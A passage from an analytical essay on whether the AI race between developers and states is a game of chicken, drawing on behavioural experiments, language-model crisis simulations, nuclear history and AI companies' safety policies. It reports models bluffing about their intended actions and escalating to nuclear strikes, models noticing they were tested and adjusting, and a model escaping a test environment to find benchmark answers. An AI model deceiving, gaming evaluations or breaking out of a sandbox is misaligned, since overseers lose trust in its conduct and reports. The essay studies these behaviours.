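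The researchers had planned to compare 60% with 90% and expected less unsafe behaviour at 90%, but they found no significant difference. They added the 10% version after seeing how participants in the other two behaved. The payoffs below, in points, follow from their formulas for players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe against Safe (T) | Both Safe (R) | Safe against Unsafe (S) | Both Unsafe (P) | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
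|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 5.4 | 61.2 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 5.4 | 27.2 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 56.4% |

With a maximum risk of 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and both players prefer racing together to restraining together. At 60% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt. No maximum risk would make it chicken, because two conditions would have to hold at once. Racing alone would have to be better than joint restraint, which is true only if the maximum is below about 51%. Against a rival that races, always choosing Safe would have to be better than always choosing Unsafe, which is true only if the maximum is above about 92%. The experiment therefore can't show which equilibrium of chicken people would reach.

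The game changes again if players can vary their choices from round to round. Fernández Domingos and Han consider four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that start with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. Always Safe is never an equilibrium, even at a maximum risk of 90%. Against a player who always chooses Safe, a rival can choose Unsafe once, at the start, and finish half a step ahead, which wins the whole prize. In a race of nine rounds, the rival runs a 10% risk of a setback and expects about 99 points, compared with 59 if it had stayed safe throughout.

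At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to start with Safe and copy each other, so that neither ever chooses Unsafe. Part of the reason is that losing now scores better than tying. Over nine rounds against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a copier who starts with Safe stays half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points. Matching the rival from the start would earn only 6.8, because the tie would expose both players to the setback. Yielding in this way protects the copier only because the rival's setback harms the rival alone.

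Participants' choices were far from any of these equilibria. At 10% and 60%, the equilibrium strategies lead to nearly constant unsafe play, and at 90% they lead to no unsafe play. The observed share of unsafe choices varied by only about eight percentage points.

Risk-taking in a separate gambling task didn't predict how people raced either. The researchers then looked for other patterns, so the findings below are exploratory. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In the statistical model the researchers specified in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the ratio was about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

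The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3. This estimate was barely significant, and not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. The estimates also suggest that, among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. Averaged over all these situations, players who were behind showed no tendency to take more risks. The experiment therefore gives only slight support to models in which the side that is behind takes more risks to catch up.

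### Small stakes and student players

None of these experiments included a disaster like the one in the worked example, where the loss is nine times the value of winning. At Santa Cruz, the worst outcome for two players who both chose hawk was to earn nothing until one of them switched. Students there earned an average of $17 for about 75 minutes, including $5 for turning up. In the technology race experiment, a setback cost a participant a few pounds at most.

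It is also unclear whether larger stakes would make people more or less cautious. Goeree and colleagues mention an experiment in which people became more cautious as the experimenters multiplied the payoffs by 20, 50 and 90. But they warn against applying their own estimates of risk aversion to losses or very large gains, and think people may seek risk when they face losses. A government that believed it was already losing a race might also seek risk.

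The students could also practise, whereas a clash between AI developers might leave no chance to try again. Two groups of students that both played hawk for half a minute lost very little money and learned something about each other. The games that Goeree and Holt's participants played only once are closer to an AI race in this respect, but they were matching pennies, not chicken.

A student also decides alone. In a company, the chief executive may want to hold back while investors want to continue, and a government has to consider voters and generals. Unlike the hawk-dove players, these organizations can negotiate, inspect each other and make commitments, which might help them avoid a clash or threaten one.

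Above all, the experimenters chose the payoffs and explained the rules, whereas AI developers have to estimate the risks for themselves.

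## Experiments with language models as players

Researchers have begun to test language models in games of chicken and simulated crises. The results matter partly because a model might one day advise one side in an AI race, or both. Defence ministries are already exploring AI for analysing intelligence and planning for crises. Researchers can also run the same crisis many times with a model and change one sentence in the instructions, which is impossible with presidents and chief executives.

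The two main studies seem to contradict each other. In one, most leading models recommended restraint in short, one-off dilemmas with the payoffs of chicken. In the other, no model ever made a concession during a long nuclear crisis, although two of the models had also taken part in the first study. Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers told the models.

### Restraint in one-off dilemmas

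*GT-HarmBench* contains 1,535 short stories about high-stakes decisions, and 379 of them are games of chicken. Each story has two versions, one for each side. The researchers asked 15 models what each side should do, then paired each model's two answers as if both sides had consulted the same adviser.

On average, both sides restrained in 77% of the chicken stories, compared with 57% of the stag hunts and 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas. Only one side restrained in another 13% of the chicken stories. These rates differed widely between models.

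| Model | Both sides restrain in chicken | Both sides restrain in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 97% | 98% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 40% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 27% |

Several models played the two games very differently. DeepSeek V3.2 almost always restrained when a clash was the worst outcome, but almost never did when the worst outcome was restraining alone. Its advice on an AI race would therefore depend on which outcome it treated as the worst.

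The models had no information about what the rival would do, so they had no particular reason to expect a gain from racing. When given that information, they often stopped restraining themselves. In a test with six models, both sides clashed in 6% of the chicken stories without this information, 26% when each side was told that the other had promised to restrain itself, and 38% when each was told that the other had signed a binding contract to do so.

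The result for contracts is partly an artefact, since two sides that were really bound could not both have broken their word. The result for promises is more worrying, because if two rivals each announced a pause and then asked a model for advice, the announcements could lead both to race.

### A nuclear crisis without concessions

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

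Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced what it intended to do, but could then do something else. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear threats and attacks carried a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that made the action more extreme, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended. These accidents created the kind of shared risk that brinkmanship relies on.

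| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it went at least as far as a tactical nuclear strike | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which its action became all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| Turns in which it did less than it had announced | 11% | 15% | 26% |
| Turns in which it did more than it had announced | 18% | 10% | 24% |
| Wins against other models without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
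| Wins against other models with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The first row overstates actual nuclear use, because the scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a tactical strike. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice.

Eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, even if only symbolically, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Losing models sometimes became less aggressive, but they never offered the other side anything.

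The models also differed in how they bluffed. Gemini was the least predictable and often did less or more than it had announced. Claude usually did what it had announced when little was at stake, but 70% of its mid-level actions, around the point where nuclear threats begin, were more aggressive than announced. Its rivals could see this record but did not adjust to it.

Threats seldom made the other side back off. After a nuclear threat or attack, the rival's next action was milder only 25% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often rivals chose a milder action when they had not been threatened or attacked.

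Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 more than the other models. Nine games had no time limit except a 40-turn maximum, and GPT-5.2 went as far as a tactical strike in 17% of those it played. Its rivals came to predict its restraint and exploited it. In the other 12 games, which had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, GPT-5.2 went that far every time it played. On the last turn of one contest over mineral rights, it reasoned that it was behind and could not recover later, then launched a tactical strike and won. Gemini twice predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back just before GPT-5.2 made its most extreme moves.

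Payne suspects that OpenAI's training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, in which a side might lose its government or face a nuclear first strike, and these higher stakes could explain part of the change. The win rates also come from only a few games.

### How much depends on the prompt

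Both studies tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model recommended restraint to both sides in at least 95% of the chicken stories, but neither made any concessions in the nuclear crisis.

The rules and briefings of the nuclear crisis help explain this. A country gained territory by escalating further than its rival, and territory decided the winner. Several briefings warned that a country that backed down would lose its allies or face more challenges. One said that defeat would mean the end of the nation's independence. The contest is a game of chicken only if each side considers a nuclear war worse than losing.

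Gemini chose all-out war in a scenario whose briefing said that the side that struck first would probably survive, while the side that hesitated faced annihilation. A player who believed this would strike no matter what its rival did. The models' refusal to concede may therefore show mainly that they acted on their instructions. That should still concern anyone who would use them as advisers, since a real government's briefing might similarly stress the danger of looking weak.

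*GT-HarmBench* measured the effect of wording. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, models chose the outcome with the highest total payoff less often, by an average of about 11 percentage points across chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. When the researchers replaced the stories with a table of payoffs, joint restraint in the prisoner's dilemma fell from about 50% to 3%. The average score in chicken rose by only 2 points, but individual models' scores changed much more. Grok 4.1 Fast's score rose by 38 points, and that of Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, fell by 47.

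Models may also be repeating what they have read about famous games. The stories in *GT-HarmBench* avoid the vocabulary of game theory, but GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each named the game behind a story correctly more than 95% of the time when asked. A model that recognizes chicken may recall the standard advice about it instead of weighing the situation. *GT-HarmBench* also reports signs that models knew they were being tested and changed their behaviour as a result, but in only 0.3% of the written reasoning examined, and models may not write down everything that influences their answers.

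Both studies describe what particular models did with particular instructions, and AI companies have since released stronger models. Neither study shows how a government or a company would act. An earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites, suggests that people could act very differently from models. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

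### Whether AI players randomize

A language model could use a random number to play a mixed strategy, but models do not seem to randomize well on their own. *Failure to Mix* (2025) gave models a business game in which the head of a start-up faces a dominant competitor, and the best strategy is to choose at random with specific probabilities. The models identified the right strategy but failed to carry it out. *GENSTRAT* (2026) compared the play of ten models with the exact equilibria of 27 games and found that none mixed as the equilibrium strategy requires, though one seemed to score as well as that strategy would have.

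If both sides in a game of chicken rely on the same model and give it matching instructions, they will probably get the same answer. They are then unlikely to reach either of the equilibria in which only one side yields. Two copies of a model are also close to the identical reasoners that Sasidevan and Sinha had in mind when they argued that rational players should both restrain.

*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* used simple programs as players instead of language models or people. Most of them learned by trial and error which choice earned more. Some maximized their average payoff, while others stood in for humans and weighed losses more than twice as heavily as gains.

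The payoffs in its game of chicken were T = 1, R = 0, S = −1 and P = −10. A player gains 1 by going straight against a rival that swerves, and saves 9 by swerving against one that goes straight. In the mixed equilibrium, each player therefore goes straight one time in ten.

When the programs had no memory of earlier rounds, most pairs ended up with one side going straight and the other swerving. When they could remember the last two rounds, some pairs still did this, while others settled into patterns in which each side swerved about 80% or 60% of the time.

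The learning programs probably did not produce those patterns by randomizing independently. Two players that each swerved at random 60% of the time would crash in 16% of rounds and lose an average of 1.6 per round, but pairs of learning programs mostly averaged close to zero. The programs may have used their memory to avoid going straight at the same time, for example by taking turns. If so, the experiment supports conventions more than it supports the mixed equilibrium.

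One type of program did not learn. It always went straight because it assumed that its rival would make the best reply to whatever it did. Programs that learned gave way to it, as a rival gives way to a developer that has visibly committed to racing. But when two of the non-learning programs played each other, they crashed in every round because neither adjusted to its losses.

None of these results shows whether a model's own payoffs affect its choices in the way the mixed equilibrium predicts, though some experiments come close. When the rival offered to pay for restraint in one version of *GT-HarmBench*, models reached the best joint outcome more often across all the games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a second game of chicken with a worse crash. But if the crash is worse for both sides, each should race less whether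 it is responding to its own payoffs or to its rival's.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) uses matching pennies with unequal payoffs, which cannot show whether models follow the mixed equilibrium in chicken. A better test would make a crash worse for only one side, tell both sides, and see which of them raced less often. If the side with more to lose raced less often, it would be behaving as people do in matching pennies. In the mixed equilibrium, its rival would race less often instead.

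## What past crises and AI developers' conduct show

Researchers set the payoffs in an experiment, but to tell whether a real race is a game of chicken, they have to infer the payoffs from what governments and companies say and do. Nuclear crises are the best-studied cases of states trying to make each other yield, but political scientists who have counted the results disagree about whether the stronger side usually wins. AI developers' statements about their rivals mostly fit a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma better than chicken. Some of their recent decisions to hold back fit chicken, though each has other explanations.

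### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles and sent the navy to stop further deliveries. Each government wanted the other to give way, and war was the worst outcome for both, so the crisis looks like a game of chicken. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw the missiles, and Kennedy seemed to have won.

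Much of the danger came from events that neither leader controlled, as in Schelling's threats that leave something to chance. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American plane without Moscow's approval. The same day, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen later wrote that the president had put the odds of war between one in three and even. If Kennedy willingly ran a one-in-three risk, the formula for critical risk implies that backing down would have been at least a third as bad for him as war, with both measured from victory. That is hard to believe when the war would have been nuclear. More probably, Sorensen recalled the figure loosely, or events had raised the risk above what either leader would have chosen.

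The public story also left out part of the settlement. On the evening of 27 October, the president's brother Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and offered a public promise not to invade Cuba. He also told Dobrynin that the United States would remove its nuclear missiles from Turkey within months, as long as the Soviet government kept this secret. The missiles were gone by the end of April 1963, and American officials denied for years that there had been a deal.

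A game with two choices doesn't include such a trade as an option, but the formula for critical risk shows its effect. In the hawk-dove example, where T = 4, S = 0 and P = −3, a side holds out as long as the chance of a clash is below 4/7, or 57%. If its rival offers it something worth 1 for yielding, S rises to 1 and the limit falls to 3/7, or 43%. The concession affects the decision as much as 14 percentage points of added risk. Kennedy gave up little, because the missiles in Turkey were already obsolete and secrecy protected his reputation. Historians still debate how much the concession mattered, since Khrushchev may have decided to withdraw before Dobrynin's report reached him.

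Even without the trade, it is unclear from the crisis why the Soviet side yielded. The United States had several times as many nuclear warheads, much stronger conventional forces in the Caribbean, and arguably more at stake so close to its own coast, and any of these could explain the result.

### Whether the stronger side wins

Two studies in a 2013 issue of *International Organization* counted many cases to try to separate such explanations. Matthew Kroenig looked at crises between nuclear-armed states. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann looked at threats by one state to use military force unless another changed its behaviour.

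| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 52 observations from 20 crises, up to 2001 | About 210 threats, 1918 to 2001 |
| Comparison | The side with more warheads and the side with fewer | Nuclear-armed and other threateners |
| What counts as success | The state achieved its main goals in the crisis | The target complied with the demand |
| Success rates | 54% (14 of 26) with more warheads, 15% (4 of 26) with fewer | 20% for nuclear-armed states, 32% for others |

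Kroenig's explanation starts from Powell's model of brinkmanship. A state with more warheads can destroy more of its enemy's forces and so expects to suffer less in a war, which raises its critical risk. Kroenig found that the advantage of having more warheads remained after he allowed for conventional military strength. He also found some evidence that the side with more at stake tends to win.

Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to forcing another state to give something up. The weapons are of little use for seizing territory, and using them would harm the threatening state so much that its target has reason to doubt the threat. After accounting for other differences between cases, Sechser and Fuhrmann found that threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states.

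The two findings could both be true. Having more warheads than another nuclear power might help in a crisis even if nuclear weapons add little to threats in general, most of which are made against states without them. But the two sides also disagree about what to count. Kroenig's cases come from a general database of international crises, and Sechser and Fuhrmann object that such a database doesn't show whether a state got what it wanted by threatening, by fighting, or because its rival cared little about the matter. A list of explicit threats, however, can miss the strongest cases of coercion, in which a weaker state gives way before anyone threatens it.

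Kroenig's 52 observations are also not independent. They are 26 pairs of states, each counted once from each side, and a crisis with several allies on one side supplies several pairs. The difference between 54% and 15% is therefore less certain than it would be with 52 separate crises. Even the states with more warheads failed to achieve their goals in 12 of 26 cases.

Kroenig's mechanism works only if the stronger side would suffer less in a clash. A lead in AI gives no such protection if one developer's failure harms everyone, so his result does not imply that the frontrunner in an AI race will prevail. Sechser and Fuhrmann's result bears more directly on proposals such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states threaten sabotage to make a rival stop a project. It suggests that a threat will often fail if carrying it out would seriously harm the state that made it.

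Nuclear weapons would probably remain part of any crisis over AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AGI will not let one nuclear power safely disarm another, because the defender can use decoys, move its weapons and disconnect its systems from networks. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders' beliefs matter more than whether those beliefs are correct. A government that wrongly feared a disarming strike might still attack first.

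### What leaders say about a joint pause

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that all his competitors would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports that in a different session, Hassabis suggested that a slightly slower pace might be good, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that. Amodei thought a joint slowdown would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh report that he agreed with Hassabis about a pause, but by Transformer's account he endorsed only a slowdown.

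If Hassabis meant that his company would stop once its rivals had stopped, then he values R above T. That fits a stag hunt and rules out chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, in which a rival's pause is an opportunity to get ahead. But he may have meant only that he would support an agreement that bound everyone. That would mean he prefers a joint pause (R) to a joint race (P), as players do in all three games, so the remark would not show which game he is in.

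The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made a different comparison in September 2026. He said that the United States could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Taken at face value, this puts the payoff from restraining alone (S) below the payoff when both sides race (P), since restraining alone is the outcome he most wants to avoid. In chicken, a player who was sure that the rival would race would hold back. Bessent's reason also fits the worked example, in which the race stops being chicken once a rival's win is nearly as bad as one's own win is good.

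### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Companies have put similar reasoning into their safety policies. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025).

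*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists five companies besides OpenAI whose policies considered how much risk their models added to the risk from competitors' models: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. A company that reasons this way may lower its safeguards after a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones.

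Anthropic went further in February 2026. It dropped its promise to stop training a model that passed a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model was safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguards already in place, and that it promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares companies' safety practices, urged Anthropic in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* to reverse the change and restore the credibility of its commitments.

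Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 2026, argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. The world might then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic says that this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separates the measures it expects to take whatever others do from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry. It has promised to follow those recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

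These policies describe a developer matching its rival, as in a stag hunt. In chicken, a rival's reckless release would be a reason for more caution. Anthropic in effect argues that S is below P even for someone who cares only about safety. This argument resembles Tan's "saviour premium" and has the same weakness. A careful developer that keeps going makes the world safer only if its research and example reduce the danger from its rivals by more than its own systems add.

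OpenAI's clause is harder to classify because its third condition allows the company to loosen its rules only if doing so adds little to the overall risk. If a second dangerous system would add a lot, as in the worked example, OpenAI would have to keep its safeguards. The clause therefore fits a stag hunt when the added risk is small, but could fit chicken when it is large.

Anthropic's decision to drop its old promise is also consistent with chicken. A developer that promises to stop whatever its rivals do has agreed to yield, so a player of chicken would want to withdraw such a promise too. If several developers make conditional promises like the one that replaced it, restraint might never begin, because each may wait until it is confident that the others are restraining themselves.

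### Holding back alone

Some developers have nevertheless held back before their rivals did. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company had noticed the model getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it this. Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of training and kept the general coding tasks.

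Moonshot then measured the effect of the filtering on its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained on the full material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but left it far more capable of hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot still competed in other areas. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

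According to Moonshot, an open model from its rival DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the hacking test. Suppose that the danger depends only on the most capable open model, as it depends on the most reckless developer in Polborn's model. Moonshot could then have kept its own score as high as 85.7% without adding to the danger, so giving up the last 4.7 points would have made nobody safer. Giving them up makes more sense if each additional capable model adds some danger of its own, which is the condition for chicken. But Moonshot could hardly control the effect of its filtering so precisely, so the extra cut may have been an accident.

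Moonshot also had reasons for restraint unrelated to its rivals' choices. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that look for software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). In July the White House had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August Kimi K3 had drawn scrutiny for escaping from a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. Visible restraint may have been an easy way to reassure the Chinese and US governments.

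Moonshot's announced rule also amounts to matching rivals, with a delay. The company aims not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it justifies the new model's remaining skills by saying that closed models at least three months old are better. As those closed models improve, the limit on Moonshot's own models rises. If their developers slowed down, Moonshot would have to slow down too.

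A larger case followed on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company paused alone, nine months after giving up its promise to do so. If it expected its rivals to carry on, it acted as the yielding side does in chicken.

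*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay Amodei (2026) published that day, gives this reading some support. It argues that the chance of misuse or loss of control depends on how carefully each developer trains, tests and protects its own models. If that is right, every careless developer adds to the danger. But the essay also proposes principles for legislation, and a company that wants a law binding its competitors has a reason to go first.

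The pause was also narrower than restraint in the one-shot models, because it covered general release, not development. A company can withhold a model from the public and still use it to write code and do research, so it may lose revenue without falling behind. The same is true of OpenAI's decision in September to limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first. A developer with a comfortable lead might also pause because it expects to keep it, as in Roussel and colleagues' model, which contains no game of chicken.

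### Two companies with the same secret

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their methods, and they are moving their own systems to newer cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

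This apparent mutual restraint between two fierce competitors is weak evidence about the race, because neither had much to gain by defecting. Publishing the methods might have brought scientific credit, but it would have exposed the company's own systems and customers to attack and angered the government. Each would probably have kept the secret whatever the other did. The two companies also consulted the same government about what to disclose and when, so their similar conduct may not have come from any strategic calculation about each other.

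The two companies reason about research itself as competitors in a race do. They point out that other countries also have laboratories, and they endorse the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Their own experience supports this, because the weaknesses already existed and if one company had stopped looking, the other would still have found them. The second developer therefore added little to the chance that these weaknesses would be found, but it did add a second place from which someone could steal the methods.

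### Why conduct rarely identifies the game

When a developer responds to what it expects a rival to do, its choice shows at most which of two payoffs it ranks higher. The table lists what each kind of conduct would show if the developer were acting on its own payoffs and had judged its rival correctly.

| What the developer does | What it shows | Games that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a pause that binds everyone | R > P | Chicken, prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt |
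| Restrains when its rival restrains | R > T | Stag hunt, or a game in which restraint is always best |
| Races when its rival restrains | T > R | Chicken or prisoner's dilemma |
| Restrains when its rival races | S > P | Chicken, or a game in which restraint is always best |
| Races when its rival races | P > S | Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt |

Only chicken has both T > R and S > P. To establish that a developer is playing chicken, an observer would have to see it race against a rival that restrains and restrain against a rival that races, with nothing else changed. If both developers had the same payoffs, one case in which one races and the other restrains would be enough. But real developers are unequal, and that inequality can lead one to race and the other to restrain even when the game isn't chicken.

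When two developers both race at full speed, outsiders can't easily tell which game they are playing. The developers may have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. They may also be playing chicken while each wrongly expects the other to give way, or be in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to stop first.

Statements could in principle fill the gaps, since a speaker can describe what it would do in situations that have not occurred. But in chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, whatever it plans to do itself, each side is better off if its rival shows restraint. A player who intends to defect still wants the other to cooperate, so a promise to cooperate carries no information. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about games like the stag hunt in 1990.

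A developer's most useful public statement depends on whether the race is a stag hunt or chicken. In a stag hunt, it can encourage its rival to show restraint by saying that it would stop if others did, as Hassabis said at Davos. In chicken, it should say that it will never stop. If Bessent was sincere in claiming that the United States cannot pause, he does not see the race as chicken. If he said it to convince China that the United States would not yield, he was making a classic move in chicken.

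An AI company's promise of restraint or boast about speed may also be meant for investors or governments, as well as for rivals. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026. They had to persuade investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were not too dangerous.

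Better evidence would come from watching how developers respond when a rival unexpectedly changes course, as Anthropic has by pausing a release. If competitors release sooner than planned because of the pause, that would count against a stag hunt, and if they hold back because of it, that would count against chicken. Release timing alone is not enough to tell which model fits, because companies plan releases months ahead. A competitor that delays may also be reacting to the same signs of danger that worried Anthropic rather than to the pause.
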